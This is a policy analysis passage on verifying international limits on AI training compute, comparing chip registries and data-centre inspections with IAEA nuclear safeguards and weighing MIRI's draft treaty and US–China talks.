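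BIS did not choose its threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, as the amount needed for a dangerous model. The figure would suit that purpose poorly, because at the same 40% utilisation, 760 chips would need more than a year to complete 10^25 operations and about 53 years to complete 5 × 10^26. But a low threshold makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a large order. A developer could get 3,300 chips through five purchases of 660, each below the BIS threshold. If the threshold were 3,300, five purchases just below it would provide about 16,500.

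Doubling the number of chips from 3,300 to 6,600 halves the time needed for the same training run, to about 45 days, whereas stealing a second 8 kg of plutonium doesn't halve the time needed to build a first bomb. An agreement on chips would therefore have to set the quantity of chips and the detection time together, and inspectors might need to visit the largest sites most often because the owners could break the rules fastest there.

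### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declared material was where the state said it was. They seem to have been good at this. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to use safeguarded material.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Its secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards".

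The negotiators who designed the original system left this gap partly on purpose. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected spies to find secret plants and thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete nuclear industry alone. They also doubted that governments would let inspectors roam freely, and had no good method for finding an undeclared site. Some of those assumptions were reasonable at the time, but the agreements were hard to change when the assumptions stopped being true.

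In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. It could do some of this under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples and asking for plant designs earlier. Other measures needed states' consent. These became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can accept on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. It has three main parts:

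- **Wider declarations.** The state must also describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, its centrifuge factories and the other buildings on nuclear sites.
- **Export reports.** Every quarter the state must report its exports of listed nuclear equipment. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery.
- **Wider access.** Inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice, or in some cases two. They can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, though a state that cannot let them in may offer another way of answering their question.

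Chip inspectors could repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq by checking every serial number in one hall and never inspecting the next. Following the wider declarations required by the Additional Protocol, they could also ask about chip-making machines, stores of high-bandwidth memory and buildings with unexplained power supplies. Under the Protocol, an omission is itself evidence, since a state has little innocent reason to hide a centrifuge factory. That argument would be weaker for a data centre, whose owner might want to hide it from competitors.

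Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council. There is no reason to expect chip inspectors to find a hidden cluster more easily without such help. The intelligence agencies best placed to help would belong to governments with their own reasons for accusing a rival.

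The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, and many states have been slow to accept it. Hiroshima for Peace reports that a few years ago, the IAEA could conclude for only 72 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating another 60. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

### Trigger lists and Iran's procurement channel

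The NPT also bars its members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the most sensitive kinds, to a state without nuclear weapons unless that material comes under safeguards. Exporting countries turned the phrase into detailed lists. The Zangger Committee published the first in 1974, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1978. These are called trigger lists because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for safeguards. In 1992, after Iraq had bought much of its equipment as ordinary industrial goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a separate list of items with both nuclear and other uses, such as certain machine tools.

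Lithography machines for advanced chips would fit the first kind of list, since nobody buys them for another purpose. Transformers and cooling equipment would fit the second. The more useful idea may be the trigger, which makes inspection a condition of sale. BIS mainly decides whether a buyer may have the chips at all. Under a trigger list, a Malaysian company could buy 10,000 H100s if it agreed to let inspectors count them.

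Such lists depend on every important supplier following them. In 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts for a smuggling network run from Pakistan, outside the normal nuclear trade. Advanced chips have fewer suppliers than metal parts do, so chip-exporting countries could probably enforce a list better, at least until more countries can make the chips.

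Iran's 2015 nuclear deal went further by requiring Iran to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related purchases from abroad and get approval for them. A commission handled most of the work. Baker calls this procurement channel the deal's one new monitoring mechanism. Its great advantage was that Iran broke the rules simply by buying a listed item outside the channel, so investigators did not need to prove what the purchase was for.

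A similar channel for chips would make a case like Megaspeed's, in which officials suspected diversion for two years without proving it, easier to deal with. If a company could lawfully acquire large numbers of AI chips only through the channel, investigators would just have to show that it had got some elsewhere. But the Iran channel could not have found a hidden purchase by itself, because a smuggler would not have asked for approval. It also depended on a political deal that collapsed. In 2025 the UN reimposed its earlier sanctions on Iran, as the U.S. government noted, and the channel ended along with the deal's other trade arrangements.

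### Where the comparison breaks down

If inspectors can account for all of a country's plutonium in its declared stores, they know that none of it is in a bomb. Accounting for chips is less conclusive, because a chip can be where its owner declared it and still be training a forbidden model. A chip inventory only identifies the machines whose use inspectors still have to check.

Uranium and plutonium also give off radiation, and enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. In Iran, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. A room that once held 3,000 H100s would have no comparable residue.

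Far more people use AI chips than handle plutonium. Banks, hospitals and universities all rent the chips, and an inspection that closes a data centre interrupts their work. The IAEA already inspects many privately owned power plants, so private ownership is a smaller difference than it may seem. Governments require the plants' operators to keep accounts and let inspectors in, and could require the same of cloud companies. But cloud companies rent out chips by the hour to customers they may not know, which power companies don't normally do with uranium.

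The value of a chip also changes quickly. Plutonium stolen today will still be usable in twenty years, whereas a stolen H100 may not be worth the electricity needed to run it in six years. That makes old losses less dangerous. But if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, the 3,300-chip quantity would fall to about 410 in two years. The IAEA has used fixed quantities for decades, while chip inspectors would have to revise theirs almost every year and persuade governments to accept the extra inspections.

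The hardest difference to overcome may be political. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, and neither has to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. They let the IAEA inspect selected sites under voluntary agreements, and the agency's conclusion for these states covers only material in those sites or properly withdrawn from them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An agreement to limit AI training would have to bind those same two countries first. The treaties in which Washington and Moscow counted each other's missiles are a closer precedent, though there were far fewer missiles than there are chips, and each side already knew roughly what the other had.

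### Baker's optimism and the sceptics

Baker drew on both kinds of nuclear agreement, and did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He reached a conclusion of "qualified optimism", arguing that with enough preparation, the main difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

Baker first considers how much monitoring governments will tolerate. Nearly every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their missile bases were. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design, a form of managed access. Baker reasons that if governments accepted this at missile bases, which are far more sensitive than data centres, they could accept inspectors reading the serial numbers of chips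 in a data centre.

He then outlines how the IAEA's methods could apply to chips. Instruments would record a chip factory's output, and monitors would check what left the factory, as American and Soviet monitors living beside each other's missile plants once did. In data centres, inspectors would check randomly chosen chips and search for undeclared ones. Satellites, informants and challenge inspections would cover everywhere else. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering with declared ones.

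Baker's cost estimates are encouraging, but they depend heavily on the significant quantity, the number of chips needed for a violation. He calculates that interruptions from nuclear inspections cost about 0.002% of the world's economic output. For chips he gets 0.006%, even on the deliberately extreme assumption that AI chips produce the entire world economy. That figure assumes a violation needs 10,000 chips for a year. With 3,300 chips and four rounds of checks a year, his method gives nearly 0.08%, about forty times the nuclear figure. The true cost would be much lower because AI chips do not produce everything, but chip inspections might not be as cheap as nuclear ones.

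The safety record Baker relies on is also limited. He found no known major failure of the strongest nuclear systems, including safeguards under the Additional Protocol, but he acknowledges that the protocol has hardly been tested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under it. He also shows that governments overcame each difficulty in one treaty or another, but an AI agreement would have to overcome all of them together, with less consensus about the danger than there was after the Cuban missile crisis.

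Baker recommends starting with a limited system that can grow, because the strongest nuclear safeguards developed that way. The Iraqi case supports him up to a point, since inspectors who already had some access could ask for more after 1991. It also shows the risk, because the first agreements left a gap that only a near-disaster exposed, and many states have still not closed it. A limited system would be safer if its founding agreement let inspectors add new methods without asking every member to ratify again.

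*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) doubts the comparison at a more basic level, although it does not reply to Baker directly. It points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. No similar measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

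This objection is weak against counting chips, a physical measurement that is easier than weighing plutonium in a pipe, but strong against some of the rules Baker has in mind. One of his examples would stop a training run once the model's hacking ability reached a certain level on an agreed test. Inspectors could count every chip in the building and still not know whether the developer had run the test honestly, or on the right model. Baker proposes building verification into the chips, for instance with a record of their activity that shows any tampering. He says researchers still have to develop a private, secure and affordable version of this.

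## What would an international system for chips require?

Baker's advice to start with a limited system that can grow leaves open who would run it. As of early December 2026, no international body is known to keep a register of AI chips, collect declarations about them or inspect the data centres that hold them. BIS comes closest, but it is an agency of one government and sees only part of the trade.

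The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that began work in 1996, agrees on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, including some chips and chip-making equipment. Each member decides for itself which exports to allow. Members tell one another about some of the licences they grant and refuse, but they don't report individual chips, and the group has no inspectors. It decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block changes to the lists. China and Taiwan are not members.

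The United States also leads several groups concerned with supply chains. In the Chip 4 talks, American, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese officials have discussed how to prevent shortages. The State Department launched the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and other partners. Its signatories promise to cooperate on everything from minerals to data centres. These governments could count most of the world's AI chips near the factory, but neither group was set up to do so.

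### Registering every chip

The least ambitious proposals would only count chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chip makers register their factories with an international body and report their output, specifications and sales. This "global compute supply registry" would warn governments about suspicious patterns but leave export controls to them. Governments could then refuse a licence or investigate a buyer. Inspectors would check the reports against factory logs, customs documents and cloud companies' purchases, sometimes without notice.

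A second record would track each chip after it left the factory. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and its entry would list its owner, location, declared purpose and every transfer. Certified auditors would visit the laboratories and data centres that held the chips. An owner who broke the rules could lose firmware updates or access to cloud services, and governments could cut off a country's supply of lithography machines and chip-design software.

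The proposal suggests storing some of this information on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries are very hard to alter. Like a published hash, a blockchain would preserve a false entry just as well as a true one.

A bigger problem is who would write the definitions. The proposal gives the job to a working group that could include an American standards agency, the European Union's trade department and the Chip 4 countries. China, which makes its own AI chips, would be reporting them to a body whose rules the United States and its partners had written.

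### Recording what chips do

A register shows who has a chip, but not what the chip is doing. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, published one of the first detailed proposals for checking this in 2023. In his scheme, each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory, and the developer would keep the data and settings from its training runs. Inspectors would choose chips from a directory of owners, read the chips' records and repeat parts of the training to check that the developer's account led to the recorded model. A large run uses many chips for weeks, so even a small sample would probably include a chip that had taken part.

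Scher and Thiergart call a related method "compute accounting". A data centre would keep a log of the work its chips did, and inspectors would confirm as much of the log as they could. They would not have to confirm every hour, as long as the unconfirmed hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

Their catalogue also includes a way to make forbidden training impractical. Inspectors would let chips exchange data quickly within a small group, such as 128 chips, but only slowly with anything outside it. The slow connection could carry a model's answers to users but not the constant exchange of results that ordinary training across many groups needs. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising because it would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code.

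The proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is more doubtful because developers have since learned to train across sites with about a hundredth of the usual communication. The size of the group of chips also matters, because 128 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete 10^24 operations in about 229 days without communicating with any other chips. That would exceed the strictest limit proposed so far.

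In 2025, Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, including Lennart Heim, described six largely independent layers for verifying compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer is security built into the chips, two are separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six to escape detection. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would catch it 88% of the time, and all six would catch it 98% of the time. But the layers might fail together, since a government that could intimidate whistleblowers could probably also tamper with the devices. Baker and his colleagues acknowledged that some of the technology had not been built or tested against serious attacks.

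### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most complete proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) until somebody knows how to do it safely. Aaron Scher, who wrote the catalogue with Thiergart, is one of the proposal's four authors.

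The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The limit is low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Since anyone can download many of those models, the draft would let people keep using them but not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

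To enforce these limits, governments would have to declare every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This computing threshold is one forty-seventh of the one in the US remote-access rule. The draft also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which ten H200s would exceed. BIS's measure does not include memory.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared buildings and submit a register. The register would list each chip's type, location, serial number where available, and connections to other chips. The country would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners. Smaller clusters might have to move, with their owners using them remotely. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make the chips and their high-bandwidth memory, and a factory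 they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The United States and China would make up the initial Executive Council, which would oversee a technical body with its own staff. Either country could veto the body's decisions. The body would receive the declarations and coordinate inspections, but both countries would get all of its information and do their own checks. If a country broke the rules, the others could start with diplomacy and sanctions and eventually disrupt its AI project.

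| Proposal | Who declares | Who inspects | What they count | Threshold | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Developers and chip owners | Inspectors the parties agree on | Chips and the models recorded on them | Left to the agreement | Left to governments |
| Scher and Thiergart | Data centres and governments | International inspectors | Chips and hours of use | Left to the agreement | Left to governments |
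| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip makers, then owners | An international body, regulators and auditors | Production, sales and individual chips | A performance benchmark, still to be chosen | Fines, export bans and loss of supplies |
| Baker and colleagues | Developers and data centres | Governments, partly through monitoring devices | Work done on the chips | Thousands of advanced chips | Left to governments |
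| MIRI's draft | Governments | The technical body, the United States and China | Clusters and training runs | More than 16 H100s; 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Sanctions, then disruption |

### One cluster, from the foundry to resale

Suppose TSMC makes 1,024 H200s for Nvidia, and a server maker delivers them to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company. The table compares what the MIRI draft would require at each stage with the situation in early December 2026.

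| Stage | Under the draft | Today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Inspectors monitor the factory and count the chips | TSMC has its own records, and each chip has a secret key, but BIS gets no quarterly report because Nvidia is an approved designer | New law |
| Delivery | Governments give 14 days' notice and wait for approval | The seller reports to BIS the following month, without serial numbers | New law |
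| Registration | Malaysia lists the chips and updates the list every 90 days | Malaysia is planning a disclosure law | New law |
| Inspection | Inspectors can stay on site | BIS can visit if Malaysia and the company agree | A treaty |
| Use | Inspectors check for forbidden training | The cloud company has customer accounts and power readings | A treaty and new technology |
| Resale | The technical body approves the move | A buyer without an American parent needs a BIS licence | New law |
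| Scrapping | Officials watch the chips being destroyed | The owner decides | New law |

Most of the missing steps are legal, since a registry is a database and companies already have much of the information it would need. The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would let the Commerce Department record the location and end user of every exported chip. Those records would cover this cluster, but not chips that stayed in the United States or that China made for itself.

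Checking how the chips are used is the stage that needs new technology. A cluster of 1,024 chips provides about 2.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 702,000 chip-hours at 40% of top speed. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to confirm what the cluster did with at least 68% of its time. They would have to confirm 92% over a full year, because a developer could spread the run over several quarters. If the developer had access to other clusters, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

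If the limit were 10^25 operations, the forbidden run would take about 7 million chip-hours, more than three times what the cluster could provide in a quarter. Inspectors could then mostly ignore a cluster of this size unless it was working with other clusters. A low limit protects against more, but inspectors have to examine far more ordinary work.

The technical body could let the cloud company's staff run old models for customers while MIRI's preferred checks were still in development, with inspectors, cameras and power meters on site. If the inspectors couldn't be confident about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. MIRI estimates that chips secure enough to monitor remotely would take two to five years to develop, though engineers might be able to add devices to existing chips within one or two years if officials were already tracking those chips.

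Two years later, the cloud company sells 256 of its H200s to 32 small firms, each of which gets one eight-chip server. Each server falls below both the computing and memory limits, so none of the new owners has a cluster that must be registered. The draft forbids breaking up clusters to avoid declaring them, but the company could have an honest reason to sell. Officials would approve the transfers and then have to watch for anyone buying the servers and reconnecting them.

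MIRI accepts this gap in its draft because it doesn't expect many loose chips to remain once governments have listed all the clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes closing it by tracking every chip from manufacture to disposal, which would mean much more paperwork for small owners. A reasonable compromise would be to keep chips in the register after they leave a large cluster and exempt only those that had never been in one.

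### Secret projects and the veto

The strongest technical argument against a treaty is that a government could sign it and hide some of its chips. MIRI's draft says intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. It describes finding those with 1,000 as less certain, and says groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

These figures suggest that a limit of 10^24 operations would be hard to enforce. A hidden site with 9,000 H100s, slightly too small for the agencies to be confident of finding it, could complete a run of that size in just over three days. Even 1,000 H100s would need about a month. MIRI can reply that it set the limit well below the point where it expects danger, so one such run would break the treaty without producing a superintelligence. But the same 9,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in 33 days, and a government willing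 to hide one site would probably hide several.

MIRI proposes several ways to find such sites. Domestic police would trace sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Governments would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or other intelligence gathering. These measures seem more likely to expose a large project than a small one, because more people would have to keep it secret.

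The draft's challenge inspections look weaker. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, much faster than under the chemical weapons treaty, but the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. If the United States suspected a secret cluster in China, China could veto the inspection, and the United States could do the same for a suspected cluster in Nevada. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it. MIRI would probably answer that neither power would sign a treaty without a veto. That may be right, but the veto would make the two countries most able to run a secret project the hardest to inspect.

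### Intrusion and concentrated power

A developer that wanted approval for a medium-sized run would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. The inspectors couldn't take storage devices away, and the most sensitive data centres could negotiate special arrangements with fewer foreign visitors. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would need those arrangements. They are also the organisations a government would most likely use for a secret project, so every exception would make other governments more suspicious. Monitoring devices like those Baker and his colleagues describe could help by reporting only whether the work was allowed, if both sides could trust them.

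Critics also worry about how the inspectors' employers could use their power. The draft mentions equipment that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how they were being used. A hospital in Brazil would then depend on two foreign governments to keep its computers running, and Brazil would have no vote on the Council unless those governments admitted it. Remote disabling goes much further than the location checks that some American companies already call a backdoor.

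MIRI admits that a government could misuse the treaty's powers to monitor chips and researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty a private company may build superintelligence and leave control of it to between one and ten people. To limit misuse, MIRI would restrict the inspectors' authority, publish more about their work and share control among countries. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. It will be much less persuasive to those who think superintelligence is decades away, because they would be accepting a powerful new authority now to prevent a danger that might never come.

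A registry that only counted chips would do less to prevent a training run, but it would also raise fewer of these worries, because its staff could not stop a run or switch anything off.

### Keeping up with the technology

The draft assumes that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls to a third every year. At that rate, the threshold would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years to still cover the training of an equally good model. Further reductions would eventually require officials to inspect home computers.

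MIRI's draft would restrict chips and also research on better training methods, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The draft describes the research restrictions as regrettable but necessary, since limits on hardware would not last without them. But checking what researchers think about and write on ordinary computers would be much harder than checking chips, and a government that doubted the research restrictions were working would soon doubt the limits on chips too.

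The technical body's director could also lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This is a sensible way to deal with slow treaties, but it only postpones the need for the United States and China to agree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts regularly revise the thresholds based on tests of models' abilities. When a new model matched an older one with less computation, the threshold would fall. Officials would learn about the improvement only after somebody had trained the model, so they would need to leave a wide margin when setting the threshold.

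### What would China and the United States gain?

China has reason to distrust a registry that grew out of American export controls. BIS designed most of the existing reports to keep chips away from Chinese companies, and the same records could help it find and punish those companies' suppliers. China would also have to declare chips smuggled into the country, which its government is unlikely to do unless the United States promises not to use the declaration against the buyers.

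MIRI's draft offers China something in return. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while the technical body would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty. That would be a big improvement for China, since BIS mostly refuses it such sales today. But selling chip-making machines would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could still stop ASML from supplying its best machines. The ban on research into better chips could also leave Huawei permanently behind Nvidia.

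Access to American chips may be worth less to Beijing than MIRI supposes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). Chinese officials might want newer chips more, but a government that discourages its companies from buying the H200 may not give up much secrecy to get them.

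The United States would have to concede more than China on inspections, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and would receive most of the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that Washington might not need an agreement for a while. If export controls kept America ahead and strong security stopped anyone from stealing its models, the government could control the most advanced AI through its own laws. Researchers at MIRI think that lead is only around six months.

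The best reason for an American president to accept mutual inspections is that US officials can't otherwise count the chips China makes for itself or see how they are used. As Huawei's output grows, export records will cover less of China's computing power, and inspections will become more valuable. But neither government is likely to accept inspectors just to get a better estimate. Each would have to believe that the other's AI project, or its own, was dangerous enough to limit.

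### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI incidents, but not about chips. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's State Council announced the same plan the next day as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title doesn't mean the talks cover only the kind of system MIRI fears.

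Bessent, who had met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, said before the November summit that the two sides would share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly said who would staff the warning channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

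Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government is known to have proposed a chip registry or inspections of data centres.

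BIS published its remote-access rule the same day. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, so Bessent's department was tightening controls on Chinese companies while he was helping to arrange cooperation with their government. The two policies can coexist, as arms control and military rivalry did during the Cold War. But the timing gave Beijing a new reason to suspect that any information about its chips would reach the people who write the restrictions.

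Trump's public statements on international rules are also hard to reconcile with a treaty. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint, but VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the regional summit in Shenzhen. He might accept a bilateral deal that he would reject from an international organisation. MIRI's draft would suit that preference better than a United Nations agency would, because it starts with a council of two. However, its limits on training are the kind of control he says he opposes.

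According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, has said that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A list of each country's largest data centres might qualify. MIRI's draft notes that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that many are already publicly known, so each side could check most of the other's list by satellite. Each side would learn little about the other's smaller or secret clusters, but the exchange would require no inspectors or new technology. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as a data centre and how to measure its computing power, and any larger agreement would require the same decisions.
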